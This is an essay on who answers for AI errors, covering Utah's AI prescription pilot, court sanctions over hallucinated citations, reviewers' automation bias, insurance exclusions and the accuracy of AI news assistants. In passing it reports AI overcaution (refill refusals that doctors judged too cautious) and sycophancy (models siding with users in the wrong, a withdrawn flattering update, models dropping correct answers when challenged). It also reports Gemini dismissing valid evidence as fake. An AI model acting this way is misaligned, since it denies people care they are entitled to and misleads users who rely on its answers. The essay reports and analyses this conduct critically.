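Malpractice suits may be a poor substitute for discipline, because they may not do much to improve care. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) compared American military patients who could sue over their treatment with those who legally couldn't. Hospitals spent about 5% less on the patients who couldn't sue, and the study found no sign that those patients did worse. An AI company may respond more strongly to lawsuits than a doctor does, because it can spread the cost of one fix over millions of consultations.

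### Proposals for licensing AI

Several people have proposed adapting the clinician's licence to software. In *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, Bressman, Shachar and colleagues argue that the federal approval process for medical devices suits tools with one narrow purpose, and that an AI doing a clinician's job needs something more like a clinician's licence. The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in Congress in January 2025, would let AI prescribe drugs if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised it and the state agreed. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for its medical board, lists a licence as one of four long-term options. Under the licence option, the FDA would evaluate the system's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency", and the licensing division would handle enforcement. The other options are supervision by a doctor, formal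 clinical trials, and continuous monitoring for problems such as declining accuracy.

Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, starts from the human professional instead. A licence used to certify that its holder had a scarce skill. Now a model may draft the diagnosis or the contract that the professional signs, and it is unclear what the licence certifies. Lovén suggests three designs:

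- A narrow credential would cover one way of working with AI rather than a whole profession. Aviation already does something similar, since a pilot needs a separate type rating for certain aircraft.
- A liability credential would make its holder strictly liable for any AI output she signs, so an injured client wouldn't have to prove that she was careless.
- An audit would certify the workflow itself, much as European financial rules require firms to audit how they produce investment research.

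In a hospital where AI drafts the reports on X-rays, the first design would require a radiologist to qualify to use that particular system, and she might have to qualify again when the developer replaced it. Under the second, she would be liable for every tumour missed in a report she signed. That would give her a strong reason to refuse a bad system, if the hospital let her. The third would examine how the system, the radiologist and the hospital's checks perform together. It fits the problem of copied flaws best, because it looks for errors that recur across thousands of reports but would seem like bad luck in any one. Lovén devotes only a paragraph to the three designs, and notes that nobody has systematically adapted the precedents to medicine, law or engineering.

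### Utah's prescription trial

Utah has gone further than any of these proposals by letting AI do licensed work without a licence. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (July 2026) reported that state and federal laws technically don't allow AI to handle prescriptions, but that Utah had waived its requirements and the FDA had signalled that it wouldn't intervene.

In January 2026, Utah signed a 12-month agreement with Doctronic, whose AI questions patients and decides whether to renew prescriptions that a clinician has already written. The agreement covers about 190 drugs and excludes controlled substances. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. Accounts of the second phase differ. According to Healthesystems, doctors will retrospectively review every decision for the next 1,000 patients, while Fierce Healthcare's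 *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check a 10% sample.

Fierce Healthcare also reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor asked for more information, a second one looked at the case, and at least one of the two approved the renewal 97% of the time. The 97% figure is generous because it counts a disagreement between doctors as a success for the AI. The state's slides give a fairer comparison, reporting that doctors agreed with the AI about as often as with each other. Doctors considered 31% of the AI's decisions not to renew overly cautious. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and the state has since started an independent evaluation.

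About three months into the trial, Utah had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. It also had no robust evidence of benefits, which it planned to measure later. The trial's first phase is too small to rule out rare harms. Even if none of 250 patients is seriously injured, the true injury rate could be as high as 1.2%, by a standard rule that divides three by the number of cases. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 patients without a serious injury.

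The doctors who regulate medicine in Utah learned of the agreement only after it had taken effect. In an April 20 letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the trial immediately. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) declined because a licensed doctor was still reviewing every refill decision. Seven months after the agreement, the trial was still in that phase, so its results show how well AI works when a doctor checks it but provide little evidence about what happens without that check.

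It is also unclear who pays if the AI makes a mistake. Normally the doctor who signs a prescription is responsible. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts hadn't decided whether the company has the same responsibility, mostly because nobody had asked them to. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI.

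Utah expanded the programme in October 2026 with three trials, covering acne treatment, prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The acne service, Nolla Health, can write a patient's first prescription, with doctors' review in three stages. The state's contract with the company, Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), specifies that it isn't an endorsement, so patients don't get the assurance of competence that a medical licence would give them. The contract also lets patients who are physically harmed sue under any law that the state hasn't expressly waived.

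### Bans on unlicensed practice

Illinois has taken the opposite approach. Since August 2025, its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act has prohibited companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for scheduling and notes, and may adopt an AI-drafted treatment plan if they review and approve it. They may not let AI conduct therapeutic conversations with clients. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

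California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, is narrower and forbids AI products to use titles or phrases that imply a licensed human is providing the care. A chatbot can still explain what a rash might be, as long as it doesn't pose as a dermatologist. The rule against falsely claiming a licence is easy to apply to AI, since the claim is false whether a person or a chatbot makes it. In May 2026, Pennsylvania sued the chatbot company Character.AI, alleging that one of its characters had claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist.

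Suits over the advice itself are harder to win. The law firm MillerKing sued DoNotPay for practising law without a licence through its "robot lawyer", but a federal judge dismissed the case in 2023 because the firm hadn't shown that DoNotPay had harmed it. The Federal Trade Commission used consumer protection law instead, and DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 after the agency alleged that the company had never tested whether its product performed as well as a human lawyer. In March 2026, the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had practised law by helping a woman try to reopen a claim she had already settled.

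An injured user can sue without licensing law. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a man who says ChatGPT's inaccurate medical advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. Licensing law mainly adds a public authority that can act before anyone gets hurt.

### The lawyer who signs

Most institutions avoid the question of licensing AI by having a licensed human sign what it produces. Courts have tested this arrangement more than other institutions have. Under a federal rule that long predates ChatGPT, a lawyer who signs a court filing certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry into the law it relies on.

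*Mata v. Avianca* (2023) made the problem famous. Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer, used ChatGPT to look for precedents supporting an airline passenger's injury claim, and it made up six cases. Schwartz wasn't admitted to practise in that federal court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the brief without reading any of the cases. When the airline's lawyers couldn't find them, Schwartz and LoDuca at first stood by them. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. The programmer Simon Willison suspected at the time that the publicity would help protect other lawyers from the same mistake, but Willison (2025) called that hope naive.

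Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material hallucinated by AI, and a few where nobody confirmed the use of AI. The database grew from 129 cases in May 2025 to 2,334 by November 23, 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). A separate count of suspected and confirmed cases in Britain reached 100 in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

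Sanctions vary widely. A federal magistrate judge in Delaware imposed $3,000 sanctions on two lawyers. A New York judge ended a case because of a lawyer's false citations, then ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had exposed them, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. On December 4, 2026, Nebraska's Supreme Court referred a lawyer for discipline over two nonexistent cases, although she denied that AI had written that part of her brief. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) notes that the court didn't determine where the citations came from. It didn't need to, because existing law requires lawyers to check their citations whether or not they use AI.

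Judges sign documents too, and they can also miss invented cases. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a Georgia trial judge signed an order that relied on two nonexistent cases to deny a request to reopen a divorce. The appeals court concluded that the husband's lawyer had apparently drafted the order, which is common practice in busy courts. It threw the order out and fined the lawyer $2,500, partly because her brief on appeal cited more invented cases.

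### Have sanctions reduced the problem?

The number of recorded cases per quarter has started to fall. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, a 19% drop. By November 23, the fourth quarter had 117. Even so, the 1,390 cases from 2026 outnumber those from all earlier years combined.

Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools for the decline, and the timing supports him. Judges have been fining lawyers since June 2023, and the cases kept multiplying for nearly three years. Sanctions may still have slowed the growth, since lawyers were using AI more and more. Sanctions can do less to deter people who represent themselves, because they have no licence to lose. Those people accounted for most of the American cases, according to an October 2025 analysis by Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford that Willison quotes. If fear of discipline caused the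 decline, cases should have fallen faster among lawyers than among people without a licence, which a breakdown by type of filer would help test.

The typical fine is probably too small to deter much by itself. Suppose checking a brief takes an hour worth $300, and one unchecked brief in 50 leads to a $2,500 fine. Skipping the check then saves the lawyer $300 and costs $50 on average. A $39,000 penalty would raise the average cost to $780 and make checking worthwhile. Embarrassment and the risk of suspension add to the deterrent effect of smaller fines, but they also depend on the lawyer getting caught.

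Invented cases are also the easiest errors to catch, because anyone can look up a citation. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, a lawyer's brief attributed made-up quotations to real cases. When the other side complained, the lawyer admitted using AI and filed a corrected brief. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the correction removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions of the cases. The lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees to use AI. The court fined him $2,500 personally and did not penalize the firm. Errors like these may be growing less visible rather than less common. Charlotin's figures can't settle that, because they include only errors a court noticed.

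When a lawyer signs a court filing, the opposing side has a reason to check it for mistakes. Scientists also put their names to their papers, but usually no one is paid to find the mistakes in them. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) conservatively estimates that papers from 2025 contained 146,932 invented references.

### How well do people check AI text?

A signature protects the reader only if the signer can find the errors. Biro and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*. Twenty doctors answered simulated patient messages using AI drafts, four of which contained errors that could harm someone. Between 13 and 15 doctors missed each error, and only one doctor addressed all four.

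Training doesn't reliably stop doctors from following wrong AI advice. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. Half of them saw AI advice that was wrong in three of six cases, and the other half saw advice without deliberate errors. The first group scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning and the second scored 85%. Experience helps somewhat. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced radiologists classified 20% of the scans correctly and the most experienced 46%. When it was correct, both groups got about 80% right.

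These experiments were small and had a high rate of planted errors, and human review can work well when someone designs the task around it. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with 80,000 women, Lång and colleagues (2023) used AI to decide whether each scan needed one radiologist or two. The radiologists did 44% less reading and found at least as many cancers. But the AI also showed them where to concentrate, and a fluent paragraph gives its reviewer no such guidance.

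### Blame without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a machine they can't really control. Just as the front of a car crumples to protect the driver, the signer absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it.

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, explains how a genuine check can turn into a formality. Let V be the number of documents that arrive in a given period, L the time it takes to review one properly, and C the reviewers' total time. Proper review is possible only if

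V × L ≤ C

AI can raise V much faster than an institution can hire reviewers. If the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers absorbs the growth for 2.6 years. After that, the reviewers skip some documents or hurry through all of them. Naito cites a study in which patent examiners searched less and granted more patents of doubtful validity when promotion left them less time per application.

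Better models don't necessarily reduce the number of errors that reviewers miss. Suppose reviewers handle 1,000 documents with an error rate of 1% and catch nine of the ten errors. A new model halves the error rate, but the number of documents rises to 5,000, so there are now 25 errors. The hurried reviewers catch only 60% of them and miss ten instead of one. Naito's argument is theoretical and applies mainly where anyone can submit documents, as in courts and patent offices. A hospital with a fixed number of patients can more easily keep up.

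A low price is a warning sign that a signature may be nominal. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Nolla's service starts at $4.99 a month. If a doctor's time costs $150 an hour, that monthly fee pays for two minutes. That might be enough for a simple acne case, but not for reading a long conversation and looking for what the AI failed to ask.

The objection doesn't apply to everyone who signs. LoDuca could have looked up six cases in an afternoon, and a lawyer who has the time and means to check deserves the blame when she doesn't. Courts can also consider how much control a signer had. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reported that the judge in the Delaware case with the $3,000 sanctions found that three lawyers had broken the rules but spared the local lawyer, who had received the brief at the last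 minute and took responsibility anyway. The crumple zone is a more serious problem for an employee whose manager sets the pace. A fair rule would hold the employer liable when it gives the signer too little time or no real power to refuse.

### Will insurance pay?

Malpractice insurance relies on errors being mostly independent. Suppose 10,000 doctors each have a 1% chance per year of a $500,000 claim. The insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, costing $50 million, and the total won't vary much from year to year. Now suppose the doctors all rely on the same model, which has a 1% chance each year of a flaw that leads to a claim against all of them. The average annual cost is the same, but in a year when the flaw appears, the insurer owes $5 billion.

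Insurers have begun to exclude this risk. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for much of the American industry, has offered clauses that exclude generative AI from general business liability cover. W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for policies that include professional liability. It applies to almost any use of AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG and Great American had also asked regulators to approve exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to use them.

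Other insurers see a market in covering AI. Armilla, a company working with underwriters at Lloyd's of London, began selling cover in 2025 for losses from AI that performs worse than expected. It assesses the model before insuring it, so a developer or operator that wants cover has to submit to an outside test. This test could serve some of the purposes of a licensing examination, and the examiner loses money if it passes a bad model.

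Insurance exclusions for AI leave the human signer worse off. A doctor whose policy excludes AI is still responsible for the prescription she signs, but her injured patient may be able to collect only from the doctor's own assets.

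## Editorial accountability in news

Journalists in most democracies don't need a licence, so no public authority vouches for a newspaper's reporters. A newspaper relies on checks before and after publication, most of which put someone's job or reputation at risk.

### From tip to correction

Suppose a reporter at a local paper hears that the council plans to close a school. She needs people with direct knowledge of the plan, or documents that show it. An official who misleads her under his own name damages his reputation along with hers. An anonymous source risks much less, which is why many editors want a second one. An editor then asks how she knows each claim and decides whether to run the story, and a copy editor checks names, dates and sums. Some magazines also employ fact-checkers, who check the text line by line and phone the people quoted. At most newspapers the reporter does this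 checking herself. Readers rarely learn who edited a story, so an editor who misses an error answers mainly to a boss.

The byline makes the reporter answerable to readers, and the publisher usually pays if the story is libellous. If a story about a local council is wrong, the council can ask the paper for a correction. If the paper refuses, the council may be able to complain to the paper's ombudsman, whom the paper pays to investigate complaints, or to a press council, which judges complaints against many publications.

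Ombudsmen and press regulators don't have much power. An ombudsman can embarrass a newsroom but can't overrule it. The Washington Post dropped the role in 2013, and the New York Times did in 2017. Britain's largest press regulator, IPSO, can order a newspaper to print a correction and decide where it appears. It can also fine a publisher up to £1 million for serious and systematic failures, though it imposed no fines in its first ten years. Membership is voluntary, and the Guardian and the Financial Times never joined.

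### How often newspapers err

In 1936, the researcher Mitchell Charnley sent newspaper articles to the people cited in them and asked them to mark the mistakes. They found errors in 46% of the stories. Scott Maier, a journalism professor, later used the same method on a much larger scale. Sources returned questionnaires on 3,287 stories from American newspapers, a response rate of 68%. *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012) reports that these sources found factual errors in 48% of the stories. They said that 21% contained a misquotation, 15% a wrong headline and 13% a wrong number. In a table reproduced by Stray, the share rises to 61% when it includes complaints such as sensationalism and missing information.

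Sources aren't neutral judges, and reporters often dispute their complaints. Sources also rated the factual errors as fairly minor, averaging 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 7. But when Irish researchers checked 54 newspaper items themselves, they found errors in 29, so oversensitive sources can't explain the whole result. Swiss newspapers did no better than American ones in a 2008 survey, with factual errors in 60% of stories. All these figures predate AI writing tools, and the rate today could be higher or lower.

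Newspapers corrected almost none of these errors. For another study, Maier asked sources about 3,600 stories from ten American papers. Slate reported that the sources who replied found 2,615 factual errors in 1,220 stories, and that the papers had corrected 23 of those stories. No paper corrected more than 4.2% of its flawed stories.

This is partly because few people complain. In an article for Nieman Reports' *Let's Talk*, Maier wrote that only about one source in ten told the newspaper about an error. Some thought a correction would do little good, and others feared that the paper would retaliate. Only four of 130 complaints produced a correction. That 3% rate is higher than the just under 2% for stories nobody complained about, but with so few corrections the difference could easily be chance.

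A newspaper that prints many corrections may be more honest than its rivals and no less accurate. The New York Times averaged one correction a day in 1982 and nine a day in 2004, when it was inviting readers to report errors by email and on a toll-free number. After National Public Radio adopted a stricter policy, it posted nearly as many corrections in one month as in the previous two years. Maier reported that errors fall markedly when reporters recheck their work sentence by sentence and when newsrooms hold people accountable for mistakes.

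### Newsrooms that publish AI text

In November 2022, the technology site CNET began publishing AI-drafted personal finance articles under the byline "CNET Money Staff". Readers had to click on the byline to learn that software had generated the text and an editor had checked it. In January 2023, the news site Futurism reported the practice, and then the mistakes. One article said that $10,000 saved at 3% interest would earn $10,300 in the first year, when the correct figure is $300. CNET audited all 77 articles and corrected 41 of them. Its editor-in-chief, Connie Guglielmo, wrote that only a small number needed substantial changes. Others had transposed numbers, incomplete company names or vague language, and some used phrases that weren't entirely original.

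CNET had assigned a human editor to every article, but the editors missed errors that the outside press later found. CNET's editors seem to have had the same trouble as the doctors who missed dangerous errors in AI-drafted messages. CNET then paused the project, and Wikipedia's editors stopped treating the site as generally reliable. Because the byline named nobody, the damage was to CNET's reputation.

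The 53% correction rate for CNET's AI stories is far higher than the 2% in Maier's study mostly because CNET looked hard for errors once it was under scrutiny. It is better compared with the 48% of newspaper stories in which sources found factual errors. Those two figures use different standards, and explaining compound interest should be easier than reporting on a council meeting, but the figures don't show that CNET's AI was much less accurate than an ordinary newspaper.

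Ars Technica made a different mistake on February 13, 2026, when its story about the attack on Scott Shambaugh quoted him saying things he had never said. The reporter, Benj Edwards, explained on social media that he had been working while ill and had used AI tools to extract quotations from Shambaugh's blog. He ended up with paraphrases and printed them as direct quotations. The blog was public, so a reporter or editor could have searched it for each quotation in a few minutes. TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* noted that Ars Technica had a written policy requiring clear labels on AI-generated material, but such a policy doesn't help editors spot a false quotation that looks genuine.

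The checks after publication worked much better. Shambaugh read the article and pointed out that the words weren't his. Two days after publication, Ars Technica replaced the story with an *Editor's Note* (2026) that called the error "a serious failure of our standards" and apologised. The editors also reviewed other recent work and found no further problems. Futurism's *Drawing Lines* reported that Ars Technica then dismissed Edwards.

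This fast correction depended on a victim who was following the coverage and had an audience of his own. Most of Maier's sources found errors and said nothing. The dismissal will probably make other reporters check their quotations, but it also gives a reporter who discovers his own AI error a reason to keep quiet about it.

### News summaries without an editor

Many people now get news from an AI assistant that no editor supervises. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, found that one in five Britons used AI to access news (Ponsford, 2026, *One in five Britons now using AI to access news*). Few check the answers against the original reporting. Only one in four ChatGPT users say they click the links (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*).

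The largest test of these assistants by journalists is BBC/EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, published in October 2025. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions, such as "Why did the US bomb Yemen?", to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. They collected the answers in May and June 2025. Their journalists evaluated 2,709 of them on five criteria:

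- accuracy, including the accuracy of direct quotations
- sourcing, meaning whether the cited source supported the claim
- separation of opinion from fact
- editorialisation, where the assistant added a value judgment that wasn't in the source
- context, meaning whether a non-expert could understand the issue from the answer

The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and some problem in 81%. Significant problems were most common in sourcing (31% of answers), followed by accuracy (20%) and context (14%). Gemini accounted for more than half of the significant sourcing problems, but the four assistants were about equally inaccurate. Of the 1,053 answers with a direct quotation, 12% had a significant problem with it. Perplexity, for example, made up statements by a trade union and by Birmingham City Council in an answer about a refuse collectors' strike.

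Some errors came from out-of-date information. Weeks after Pope Francis died, three of the assistants still named him as the current pope in some answers, and Copilot did so while also giving the date of his death. The assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions.

These results don't establish the error rate of current assistants. The models are from mid-2025, and in the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant problems had already fallen from 51% to 37% in the six months since its first test. The questions also asked the assistants to use the broadcaster's material where possible, which ordinary users seldom do and which may have made sourcing harder. The judges worked for organisations that compete with AI assistants for an audience. The results also don't show that assistants are worse than newspapers. For a fair comparison, researchers would have to ask the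 same sources to mark the errors in both AI answers and newspaper stories.

The EBU was still citing the 2025 figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). In a newer study, Stanford researchers asked six chatbots multiple-choice questions about each day's BBC reporting for two weeks in February 2026 and collected 12,600 answers. The best three systems got more than 93% right, according to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026). Accuracy fell by 16 to 17 percentage points when the chatbots had to answer without options.

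The Stanford researchers traced over 70% of the errors to the search for evidence. The chatbot either found nothing relevant or answered from a different article on the same topic. When it found the right article, it almost always gave the right answer. All six chatbots did worst in Hindi, where they often relied on English sources. When one chatbot was asked about India's share of the world's merchant sailors, its figure came from an English-language industry site and differed from the one the BBC had reported in Hindi.

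The chatbots also had trouble with questions that contained a false detail, which an editor is expected to notice. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports that the most vulnerable model accepted the false detail 64% of the time. Four leading models scored between 88% and 96% on accurate questions, but between 19% and 70% on those with a false detail.

An assistant's private answers also escape the usual complaints procedure. In the 2025 study, ChatGPT wrote that Merseyside Police had reopened a murder investigation after a court cleared Peter Sullivan, who had spent 38 years in prison. According to the BBC article it cited, the new investigation had begun during his appeal. A BBC journalist said the mistake was unfair to the police and "would lead to an editorial complaint". If the BBC had broadcast the mistake, the police could have complained to the BBC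 and then to Ofcom. But the police, like people defamed by a chatbot, could not see ChatGPT's answers to other users.

News outlets get some of the blame for errors that AI assistants make. In separate BBC research, 42% of British adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of it contained errors. Gemini once used a satirical Radio France segment as evidence in an answer about Elon Musk and named Radio France as the source, which put the broadcaster's reputation at risk over an answer it hadn't written or seen.

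### Sites that nobody edits

Some websites publish AI-written news automatically and name no editor. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, looked for sites that published a lot of AI text with little human oversight and didn't tell readers. It counted 49 in May 2023 and 1,271 two years later. Some were easy to spot because they had published the model's error messages as articles.

These sites can look like ordinary newsrooms. BNN Breaking had bylines and millions of readers, but former employees told the New York Times in 2024 that it used AI to reword other outlets' stories. BNN once put a photograph of Dave Fanning, an Irish broadcaster, on a story about a sexual misconduct trial that had nothing to do with him, and Microsoft's MSN portal featured the story. Fanning sued BNN and Microsoft, and BNN later went offline. Microsoft was easier to hold responsible because it had an address,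 money and a reputation to protect.

Advertising companies could also apply pressure. In 2023, NewsGuard found advertisements for 141 well-known brands on AI-generated sites, most of them placed by Google's advertising service. If Google stopped paying a site that published invented stories, the owner would lose the reason for running it. This wouldn't deter a government that runs such sites for propaganda, because it doesn't need the advertising money.

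AI assistants can also pick up false stories from these sites and repeat them. In August 2025, NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* reported that leading chatbots repeated false news claims 35% of the time. A year earlier they had declined to answer 31% of the questions, but once they could search the web they answered all of them, sometimes using unreliable sites. The latest results, from a test by NPR and NewsGuard of falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia, are better. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reported that chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than search engines. The AI summaries above search results did worse. The two tests used different claims, so they can't show how much chatbots improved.

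A safer design is to restrict what the assistant can read. ChatEurope, a chatbot run by a group of European media organisations, answers only from news articles that journalists have checked. Readers can complain to the outlet that published the article, but the chatbot could still misreport what the article says.

### What the EU's labelling exemption rewards

Article 50(4) of the European Union's AI Act requires anyone who uses AI to generate text, and publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest, to disclose that it is artificial. The duty doesn't apply if the text has undergone "a process of human review or editorial control" and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The Act set August 2, 2026 as the starting date. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying parts of the Act, including the deadline for developers to add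 machine-readable marks, but not the date for publishers. For large companies, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The exemption makes sense in principle because a responsible editor can correct mistakes, which a label can't do. But the Act doesn't define how thorough the review must be. CNET's articles would probably have qualified, since an editor had read each one and the company took responsibility for them. If a site published 600 AI articles a day and employed one editor for eight hours, she would have 48 seconds for each article, which is enough time to approve it but not to look up a quotation.

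Publishers have a reason to prefer this kind of review to a label. *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) found that the label made people rate headlines as less accurate and less worth sharing, even when the headlines were true or written by a human. A publisher can avoid this effect by paying someone to skim the text.

To make the exemption harder to abuse, the first draft of the Commission's voluntary code of practice, from December 2025, asked publishers that rely on it to record who was responsible, how the review worked and when the article was approved. An investigator could use these records to find the responsible editor or discover that a site had none, but couldn't use them to distinguish the editor with 48 seconds from one who spent an hour. A regulator could tell them apart by checking the facts in a random sample of approved articles,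 and could make the exemption depend on the results by withdrawing it from publishers with too many uncorrected errors.

Article 50(4) does little about AI assistants because it covers published text, and a private answer to one user probably doesn't count. The Act also requires companies to make sure people know they are talking to an AI, but most ChatGPT users already know that.

### Could an AI company run a corrections page?

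Developers do fix errors, but usually without telling the people who saw them. News sites have done the same. Craig Silverman, who studied newspaper corrections, called "scrubbing" an error from an online article without a notice "in effect, a cover-up" (quoted in RJI's *Dodging the Memory Hole 2016*). AI companies scrub errors by default, because a new model or a fresh search replaces the old answer and leaves no trace of it. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks, and called its report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Someone who asked on Sunday wouldn't know the answer had changed.

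Companies have occasionally explained their mistakes in public. In May 2024, after Google's AI Overviews suggested putting glue on pizza, the head of Google Search published an account of what had gone wrong and what the company had changed. A year later, OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering ChatGPT update and explained why its tests had missed the problem. Apple suspended its AI summaries of news alerts in January 2025, after the BBC complained that one had garbled its alert to say that the man accused of murdering an American insurance executive had shot himself. These cases show that complaints and bad publicity can get companies to act, but the companies were responding to a few famous embarrassments, and none of the three produced a running list of false answers that users could consult.

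Outsiders keep the closest thing to such a list. The AI Incident Database, for example, has an entry on the Ars Technica retraction. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) uses 9,705 entries from three such collections to classify how organisations respond to AI failures, from corrections and restrictions to denial. But each entry is based on one media article, so the data leave out errors that no journalist noticed, and the study doesn't check whether a promised fix happened or worked.

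A developer could keep a more complete log because it can search its own records. It would have to group errors by claim, since a list of every wrong answer would be too long to read. One entry might record that in late May 2025 some answers named Francis as pope, although Leo XIV had succeeded him on May 8. It could also include how many users received the error and how often the current model still made it. The log would describe the false claim without quoting anyone's chat, so conversations would stay private.

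An independent body could also handle complaints about AI answers. Meta set up its Oversight Board in 2020 to review decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram, and agreed to follow its rulings on individual posts. The board receives hundreds of thousands of appeals a year and decides a few dozen. A similar body for AI would have to be just as selective, but each ruling could achieve more if the body chose complaints that revealed a pattern, because the resulting fix could help everyone who asked the same question.

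The larger obstacle is that admitting errors can hurt business. Porlezza and colleagues describe journalists as facing a prisoner's dilemma, in which each is better off hiding errors although all would gain if everyone admitted them. A reporter who corrects every mistake looks careless beside colleagues who correct none. Similarly, an AI company that published its errors would look worse than competitors that didn't. The BBC/EBU report asked developers to publish their accuracy results regularly for each language and market. If regulators required this of every developer, a company that disclosed its errors would no longer stand out, and Full Fact and others could check the published figures by asking the AI systems the same questions.

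## Correction by readers, colleagues and reviewers

Most false statements never reach an editor, a court or a licensing board, and if anyone corrects them, it is usually someone who happened to hear them.

### Repair in ordinary talk

In *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (1977), Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks described how people correct errors in conversation. Speakers fix most slips themselves, often before they finish the sentence. If the speaker doesn't notice a slip, the listener usually points it out and lets her fix it. Ann says that the library closes at five on Sundays, Bob asks "Sundays?", and Ann says "Saturdays, I mean." Listeners correct speakers outright much less often, and they tend to soften the correction with "I think" or a joke. Dingemanse and colleagues studied informal talk in 12 languages for *Universal Principles in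 the Repair of Communication Problems* (2015) and found that listeners asked for a repair about once every 1.4 minutes. Many of these requests concerned a misheard word, but the same procedure works for false statements, and the listener may need to say only one word.

Listeners also judge whom to trust. In *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), Sperber and colleagues distinguish checking the source (whether the speaker knows the subject and means well) from checking the content (whether the claim fits what the listener already believes). Children start checking sources by the age of three or four, when they prefer to learn new words from someone who has named familiar objects correctly.

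A user who knows something about the subject can still check what a chatbot says. Judging how reliable the chatbot is as a source is harder, because ten good recipes are little evidence about its answer on drug interactions. Chatbots also do less than people to prevent and fix misunderstandings. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh et al., 2024) reported that models produced 77.5% fewer clarifying questions, checks of understanding and similar moves than people did.

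A private chat also has no audience. If Ann is wrong about the library at a dinner party, any of six people can correct her, including one who works there. A chatbot's only listener is often someone who asked because she didn't know. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) tested models on posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. Other users had judged all the writers of the chosen posts to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in about half the cases. These were moral judgments rather than facts, but in those cases a writer who had asked only a chatbot would not have heard the objections that the forum's users raised.

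### Correcting a chatbot

When a user does object, the model may give in too easily. In *Are You Sure?* (2023), Laban and colleagues asked models questions and then challenged their answers, whether or not they were right. The models changed their answers 46% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 17% on average. In *SycEval* (2025), Fanous and colleagues argued against models' answers on mathematics and medicine. The models changed from wrong to right in 44% of cases and from right to wrong in 15%.

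Models can also reject valid corrections. In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried to convince Google's Gemini 3 that the year was 2025. It dismissed the news articles he showed it as fakes until he turned on its search tool. *Feedback Friction* (2025) found a milder version of the same problem in a controlled test. Models given repeated, specific feedback by another model that had the correct answers still fell short of the accuracy they could have reached by accepting all of it.

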